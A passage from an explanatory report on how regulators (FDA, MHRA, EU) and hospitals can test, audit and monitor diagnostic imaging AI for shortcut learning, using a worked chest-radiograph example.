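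The paper mainly proposes assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The first stage would be an exam covering clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviour, communication and generalizability. The second would test the device in more realistic conditions, for example on past patients' records or in a "shadow" deployment, where the software runs alongside the staff without affecting care. The standard might be a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in DHInsights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026).

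The FDA treats the opacity of generative AI devices as a reason to examine their behaviour, not to demand explanations. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency cites two studies that describe generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current framework.

Exams are a fair test of doctors partly because examiners know roughly how a person arrives at a right answer. A model may arrive at one in a way no doctor would. For example, models answered Asadi and colleagues' image questions without being given the images. An exam for devices should therefore include some questions with the image withheld, which the device should refuse to answer, and others with the image replaced by another patient's.

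Comparing a model with the median clinician can also hide its use of a shortcut. The chest network in the earlier example found 922 of 1,000 cases of pneumothorax, but only 40 of the 100 in patients without a drain. If the median radiologist found 85% of cases both with and without a drain, the network would pass because its overall score was higher. It would still miss 60 untreated patients, four times as many as the radiologist.

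The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA called for risk-based oversight. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that other groups representing health care providers wanted developers held responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), objected to the idea of general "competency". It wants developers to show, task by task, where a system performs reliably and where it does not. This would help auditors, because a developer tested on the task "detects pneumothorax before treatment" could not rely on results from patients who had already been treated.

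Many of these devices will run on a model that another company owns. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA would evaluate the finished device, but suggests that the model's owner could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to cite. Such a file could be useful if it gave the FDA access to full reasoning traces, which device makers and hospitals often cannot see. A general description of the model would add little. Covington says formal policy could take months or years.

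### A British workshop on explanations

The MHRA has looked at explanations more directly through the AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and companies study real products together. On March 18, 2025, the agency held a virtual workshop with participants from the MHRA, the National Health Service, NICE (which writes England's treatment guidelines), industry and universities. It published the results that October in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal MHRA policy and places no obligations on developers.

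The participants discussed OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from the patient's records, and a second matches those facts to treatments using guidelines and clinical trials. In breakout groups, the participants considered three ways to explain OncoFlow: a written statement of how the system works, a flowchart of the steps that led to a recommendation, and numerical methods such as SHAP.

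They suggested that the MHRA write separate criteria for developers, regulators, clinicians and patients, and perhaps endorse a template for the written statements. They also wanted explanations to show what the system had left out, such as a missing data source, and screens to give a summary first and details on request. Showing omissions helps clinicians most, because they can often supply the missing fact.

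The participants were less sure how to tell whether a numerical explanation is any good. They pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining. Some saw a benefit in checking whether several methods agree and whether clinicians find the results plausible. An audit can't safely rely on either check, because two methods can share a flaw, and a plausibility check would count against a heatmap that correctly showed the model relying on the drain.

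The MHRA report also cites BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American standard on managing the risks of machine learning. The standard recommends that explanations include the weight of each feature where possible, and that developers of opaque systems justify the opacity and take other precautions. The second recommendation is more useful for scans, because pixels have no meaningful weights.

### Duties and rights in the European Union

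European law goes further because it binds both developers and hospitals. The AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside approval under EU device law, as most diagnostic software does. The approving body is meant to check compliance with both laws in one assessment.

Article 13 of the Act requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Neither article specifies an explanation method or a test of fidelity. A developer could argue that good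 instructions and a well-chosen threshold satisfy both articles without a heatmap.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law instead.

Article 86 gives people a right to have whoever used the system, here the hospital, explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. However, the right applies only to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public health services. If ordinary diagnostic software missed a patient's collapsed lung, the patient would generally have no claim under Article 86, but a patient whom software ranked too low in an emergency department might.

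A second right comes from data protection law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified it on February 27, 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

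The ruling comes closer than any of the device rules to meeting the needs of an audit. The explanation has to describe what the company actually did with the data, so a plausible story about the score would not be enough. The court's example is also a small intervention, in which someone changes the data and reports the new result. For the chest network, this would mean telling a patient how far the score falls when software erases the drain from the image.

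However, the right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. Software that cleared films as normal without a human reader could well fall within it, but software that only advises a radiologist probably would not, unless the radiologist followed its score so closely that the score in effect determined the decision.

### Performance evidence alone

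None of these laws and guidelines sets a test that an explanation must pass. Regulators could set one, or they could judge devices by their performance, as Ghassemi and colleagues suggest. Performance evidence shows directly how often a device is wrong, and most developers have to collect some of it anyway.

It would catch the drain problem only if the study included enough untreated patients and reported them separately. If 100 of 1,000 pneumothorax cases were untreated and the model detected 40 of them, the developer could put the true detection rate for untreated patients between about 30% and 50%. In a study of 100 cases with the same proportion untreated, there would be only ten such patients. If the model detected four of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and the developer could fairly call the result inconclusive.

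A developer can game this standard by choosing hospitals where most patients have already been treated, or by leaving the subgroup out of the report. The regulator can prevent both by specifying the subgroups and the minimum number of patients in each. Most of the effort then goes into finding and labelling the rarer patients, but knowing which subgroups to specify is harder.

Regulators could also allow more uncertainty at first and require monitoring after the device goes on sale, a tradeoff the FDA raises in its discussion paper. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to accept it in practice. With the chest network, the first hospitals to use it would be the ones to discover the missed patients.

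### A reporting card without pass marks

The card that Lago and colleagues designed for reporting tests of explanations is not FDA policy, but regulators could require it. This would add little cost for developers who have already done the tests. It would also reveal which developers had done none and help buyers compare products.

The card would not keep a bad explanation off the market, and its numbers could mislead. On Poolpol and colleagues' breast scans, gradient attention rollout had nearly the same deletion score whether patches were blacked out or hidden by attention masking, but it clearly beat removing patches in random order only with masking. A developer could accurately report the black-patch score and leave out the score for random order, so every card should give both.

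### Fidelity tests with a named protocol

A regulator could instead require every explanation shown to clinicians to pass set tests of fidelity to the model. The rule would have to specify how the tester removes parts of an image. Heatmaps that look much the same after the tester scrambles the network's weights would fail. The developer already has the computer and network access needed to run the tests, which don't require clinicians.

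The network that relies on the drain would easily pass a fidelity test if its heatmaps marked the drain. The test protects users only from false explanations of a model, so a regulator would be wrong to treat a pass as evidence that the device is safe.

Developers would also have an incentive to adjust their heatmaps to the test, for example with the kind of processing that Song and colleagues used to raise scores. Requiring both a deletion and an insertion test would make this harder, because different kinds of map score well on each. Developers could most simply avoid the rule by selling the device without an explanation. Radiologists might lose nothing, because heatmaps have done little to help them catch errors, but the regulator should still ask for the heatmaps in the application, where an auditor can use them.

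### A transparent comparator in every submission

Regulators could ask each developer to report the results of a transparent model on the same patients. This would reveal opaque models that add little to an existing score and test sets that are too easy. In the European lung trials, for example, the Brock model's results showed how much of the ranking could be achieved using nodule size alone.

For lung nodules, the comparison takes little extra work, because the Brock model exists and most of its inputs are routine. Pneumothorax has no equivalent points score, and developing one just to satisfy a rule would be wasteful. A developer could also choose a weak comparator, or patients for whom the comparator was never intended, so the regulator would have to specify the comparator and the mix of patients for each type of device.

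The comparator can be the shortcut itself and need not be a good medical model. In the example, a rule that flags every film with a drain would find 900 of the 1,000 cases of pneumothorax, almost as many as the network's 922. This would show that high sensitivity on these films is poor evidence that the network can recognize a collapsed lung, though it would not prove that the network uses drains. The comparison takes minutes once someone has recorded which films show a drain.

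### Intervention audits for high-risk devices

The most demanding option is a compulsory intervention audit. Suppose an auditor takes 200 films of patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the network flags 196 of them. When the auditor erases the drains, the network flags only 80. As a control, the auditor instead erases objects of similar size that should not matter, such as electrodes away from the lung, and the network still flags 193. The drain was evidently necessary for more than half of the original flags.

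The main advantage of this audit over performance evidence is that it needs no films of untreated patients. It can't estimate exactly how many untreated patients the network will miss, because a lung that has begun to re-expand around a drain looks different from one that has just collapsed. Based on the result, the regulator could require a study of untreated patients before approval.

Audits of this kind are expensive. The Sybil audit, for example, needed an image generator and two radiologists to check its output. Edits can change more than the auditor intends, so a regulator would also have to ask for control edits and evidence that the generator makes only the intended changes.

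Developers might choose edits they already know the network will pass, or train the network on films from the same generator. That training would be useful if it taught the network to find the lung edge, but the network might learn only to recognize the generator's faint traces and perform well when they are present. An independent auditor should therefore choose the films and use a generator the developer has not had access to. The developer could know in advance that drains, printed markers and electrodes are on the list, because the honest way to prepare is to stop the network relying on them.

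The FDA could make such an audit compulsory through special controls, the binding conditions it sets for particular types of moderate-risk device, but it would have to decide which devices are risky enough to need one. The discussion paper rates generative AI by how independently the software acts and how bad an error would be, and the same criteria would work for image networks. Software that clears films with no human reader would need the full audit, while software that only moves urgent films up a radiologist's list might need just the drain test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would tempt manufacturers to design around them. A developer could describe a product as sorting the list even though hospitals leave the films at the bottom unread for days. The number of edits should therefore rise gradually with the risk, and the FDA should judge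 that risk by how hospitals use the product as well as by its label.

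## What could a hospital ask for before and after it installs a model?

A regulator has to judge a model for every hospital that might buy it, but a single hospital can test the model on its own patients, choose its own threshold for flagging a film, and track the results for as long as it uses the model.

Local tests can expose serious problems in a widely used model. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis predictor from the health-record company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it. Bellibatlu (2026) recounts in *RISED* that the model had an AUROC of only 0.63 and missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic has since substantially revised it.

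Many hospitals do not run such tests. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. The survey covered predictive models in general, so the figures for software that reads images could differ.

Hospitals usually lack some of what a full audit requires. Vendors seldom hand over a model's weights, so a hospital cannot scramble them to test a heatmap. Few hospitals have films with diagnoses that several experts have confirmed, and a small hospital may employ nobody who can analyse the results. The missing weights matter least, because a hospital can learn a lot by sending films to the software and recording the scores, but it is much harder to do without confirmed diagnoses.

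### Guidance from the accreditor

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit founded by clinicians. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, data security and quality monitoring, according to *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* in Becker's Hospital Review. None is specifically about explanations.

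*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in JAMA, says hospitals should ask vendors for data on bias and for a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Hospitals should also test the model on local data and audit it regularly for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* adds that hospitals should decide who is responsible for monitoring. They can monitor the model themselves or pay another company to do it, such as the supplier of their record system. Paying a company may be the best option for a small hospital, but a company that monitors a model it also sells has a reason to play down problems.

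The guidance is voluntary, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that hospitals can interpret local validation flexibly and that the Joint Commission planned to offer a voluntary certification later. This flexibility makes the guidance practical for small hospitals, but it also means a hospital could say it follows the guidance whether it tests 20 films or 2,000. A certificate would be more informative if it required test results as well as a written policy.

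### The end of the compulsory model card

Until December 28, 2026, US hospitals also have a legally required source of information about some models. Since January 2025, companies that want federal certification for their health-record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, its training data and how the developer validated it. On October 26, 2026, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, finalized a rule, HTI-5, that removes this duty from the December date, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The rule also removes the duty to apply risk management to these tools.

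ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Two years earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and developers to "show me the source attributes!"

A large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams. This is a good objection, because a purchasing committee can compare a list of training hospitals with its own patients, even if a doctor on a night shift has no use for the list. *ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance handbook for academic medical centres, had made the 31 attributes a required document for any clinical AI tool a centre was considering.

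Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the attributes into the purchase contract and to require them again with each update. A hospital that already uses a sepsis alert from its record supplier should also save a copy of the current attributes before December 28.

The repeal matters less for the chest-radiograph reader. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified health-record software. It probably never covered a separate imaging product, so a hospital buying one has always had to ask for this information.

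### RISED, a test with three verdicts

A hospital can learn from documents what the vendor found on other patients. Bellibatlu proposes a set of tests, called RISED, for a hospital or developer to run before a model goes live. The main demonstration used a model that predicts which of 2,000 simulated patients will have an adverse event. The model had an AUROC of 0.961 but failed two of RISED's five parts.

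| Dimension | What it measures | Default pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Decisions that flip after harmless changes to the input | Under 5% | 6.4%, fail |
| Inclusivity | Gap in AUROC between the best- and worst-served groups | At most 0.05 | 0.059, inconclusive |
| Sensitivity | Patients whose result changes when the threshold moves | At most 10% | 19.9%, fail |
| Equity | Correlation between scores and medical need | At least 0.70 | 0.60 or 0.73, depending on the measure of need |
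| Deployability | Speed, and agreement between single and overall explanations | 500 milliseconds; 50% of patients | 1.4 milliseconds; 86%, pass |

The verdict on each of the first three depends on a 95% confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval is on the right side of the pass mark and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The result for the gap between groups, for example, was inconclusive because its interval of 0.042 to 0.066 includes the pass mark of 0.05. Equity gets no pass or fail, because the answer changes with the measure of need.

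The high AUROC makes the two failures look more surprising than they are. The simulation calculated each patient's outcome from the same facts that the model received, plus some noise, so a high AUROC was almost guaranteed. Bellibatlu acknowledges this and repeats the tests on three real datasets. On the two large ones, the model passed on reliability but failed on inclusivity and sensitivity.

The sensitivity test is too strict to be useful at its default setting. It moves the threshold from 0.5 to as low as 0.1 and counts the patients whose result changes. Any model that gives more than 10% of patients a risk between 10% and 50% therefore fails, even if those risks are exactly right. Moving the threshold to 0.45 or 0.55 changed the result for only about 2% of patients. A hospital should test the range of thresholds it might use.

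Whether the model is judged reliable depends on which input changes the tester chooses. Adding random noise flipped about 10% of decisions, while raising every patient's age by 5% or 6% flipped about 3%. With the age changes alone, the average would have been below the pass mark.

The check on explanations is the weakest part. It counts the patients whose top SHAP factor is also among the three most important factors overall. Bellibatlu calls this faithfulness, but the test compares SHAP only with itself. A method that ranked age first for every patient would score 100%, even if the model ignored age.

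Bellibatlu based the pass marks on convention and personal judgement, and did not test neural networks or images. Hospitals could still borrow the three verdicts and the practice of setting pass marks before the test. "Inconclusive" would be particularly useful to a small hospital, which might otherwise treat a lack of evidence as a pass.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, and three experts support the plan, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that hospitals hesitate to adopt software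 without FDA approval when they cannot tell whether it counts as a device, and that researchers' models may face more scrutiny than equivalent models from health record vendors.

There is a good case for treating a centre that builds its own model differently from an ordinary buyer, because it has the weights, training data and staff that a buyer lacks. It can run every test of fidelity and search inside the model for shortcuts. But the builders would be judging their own work, using patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. If doctors there always put in a chest drain before ordering an X-ray, local testing would never show that the model relies on seeing the drain. A separate framework should therefore require someone outside the development team to run the tests, and new tests before another hospital adopts the model.

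### Buying a chest-radiograph reader

Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest films a year, each from a different patient, and 500 of them show a pneumothorax. In 450 of those, the patient already has a chest drain. The hospital wants software that moves films with a suspected pneumothorax to the top of the radiologists' list. This would help the 50 untreated patients most.

The hospital first asks the vendor for the information in the 31 attributes and for separate detection rates for patients with and without drains. It also asks whether it can see the raw scores, change the threshold, submit altered films and refuse an update. If the product shows heatmaps, the vendor should provide a fidelity test that states how the tester removed parts of the image and how well removing them in random order did. Audits have shown that overall figures can hide failures in both detection and heatmap fidelity,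 which supports asking for the separate rates and the details of the fidelity test. The other requests are a matter of judgement.

Next, the hospital needs a local sample. If the software detects a share *p* of *n* cases, the margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5, so 100 cases give a margin of at most 10 percentage points. A reasonable sample might look like this:

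| Films | Number | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | At most 10 points |
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 100 | At most 10 points |
| No pneumothorax, chosen at random | 460 | 2 points, if 5% are false alarms |
| Drain but no pneumothorax | 50 | At most 14 points |

Two radiologists who each spent a minute on every film would need about 24 hours in total. Finding the 100 untreated patients is harder because a random sample would have to include about 100,000 films. The hospital can instead search two years of radiology reports, but this will leave out any pneumothorax that the radiologists missed at the time. The formula is standard statistics, but the 10-point margin is a judgement.

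(Hospitals should do this arithmetic themselves. Bellibatlu estimates that 1,500 patients give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference from a 5% flip rate. The usual calculation gives about 3,700.)

Suppose the software flags 98 of the 100 treated patients, 40 of the 100 untreated ones and 23 of the 460 films without a pneumothorax. Pneumothorax is far more common in the sample than in the hospital's ordinary work, so the team has to convert these rates to a normal year. Over that year, the software would correctly flag 441 treated and 20 untreated patients and raise 2,475 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

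The team can then try other thresholds. A lower one might detect 70% of untreated patients but raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12%. Each year, the software would find 15 more untreated patients but produce 3,465 more false alarms, or 231 for each extra patient. The radiologists should judge whether that is worthwhile. The three-site study is strong evidence for setting the threshold locally. The team should check its chosen threshold on films it did not use in making the choice.

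A hospital can compare the software with a simple rule, "flag every film with a drain". Of the 200 films with a pneumothorax, the rule flags 100 and the software flags 138, so the software can detect something besides drains. But suppose the software also flags 30 of the 50 films that show a drain and no pneumothorax. That is 60%, compared with 5% of the randomly chosen films. The software may be responding to the drains, or to something else about these sicker patients.

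A small intervention audit can distinguish between these explanations, and it requires only the software's inputs and outputs. The team has someone erase the drains from 40 flagged films and, as a control, erase the electrodes instead. If 22 flags disappear when the drain is erased but only one disappears when the electrode is erased, the software depends heavily on drains. The team can also move the printed side marker, a change that had a very large effect on the COVID-19 networks. If the product writes reports, the team should submit one request with no film attached and another with a different patient's film. Published audits support these tests, but the choice of 40 films is a judgement, and that number is enough to detect only large effects. The team must keep the edited copies out of patients' records.

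On these results, the hospital should not use the product to sort its list. The product would not flag most untreated patients, who would then wait behind thousands of patients flagged by mistake.

### After installation

Suppose the vendor retrains the network, and in a second test on new films it detects 80% of untreated patients, with the other rates unchanged. The hospital could then run it silently for two months, recording its scores on current patients' films without showing the scores to anyone. Bellibatlu places a silent trial between tests on stored data and use in care. The trial can reveal practical faults, such as a portable X-ray machine whose films the software cannot read.

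Once radiologists can see the flags, the hospital should log the software version, score, threshold, scanner and final diagnosis for every film, and whether a drain was present. The log has to include unflagged films because they include the patients the software missed. It should also record when radiologists overrule the software. Such records were informative in a Medicare pilot of AI for approving treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. These figures became public only because the government had kept records and a lawsuit obtained them.

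Accuracy on untreated patients is the most important thing to monitor, but it takes the longest to measure. At about four such patients a month, the hospital needs five months to collect 20. If the software still detects 80% of them, it should miss about four, and the chance of it missing nine or more is only 1%. Nine or more misses in 20 would therefore be a sensible trigger for suspension. But if detection had fallen to 50%, this rule would still fail to trigger a suspension a quarter of the time.

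The hospital therefore needs faster signals as well. The software should raise about 246 flags a month, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 200 or above 290. If the count falls outside that range, the hospital should investigate but not automatically suspend the software, because a winter with more sick patients could also be the cause. Changes in heatmaps are an even weaker warning sign, as the results from Hanoi showed.

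The hospital should suspend the flags at once if the vendor installs a new version without notice, because it then has no test results for the software it is using. If the hospital gets a new X-ray machine, it should return the software to silent running for films from that machine until the team has tested a sample of them. Good evidence shows that changes like these can spoil a threshold, but the exact triggers are judgements, and the hospital should write them down before the software goes live, before anyone depends on it. It should also practise working without the flags, so that radiologists can go back to their ordinary list when the software is switched off.
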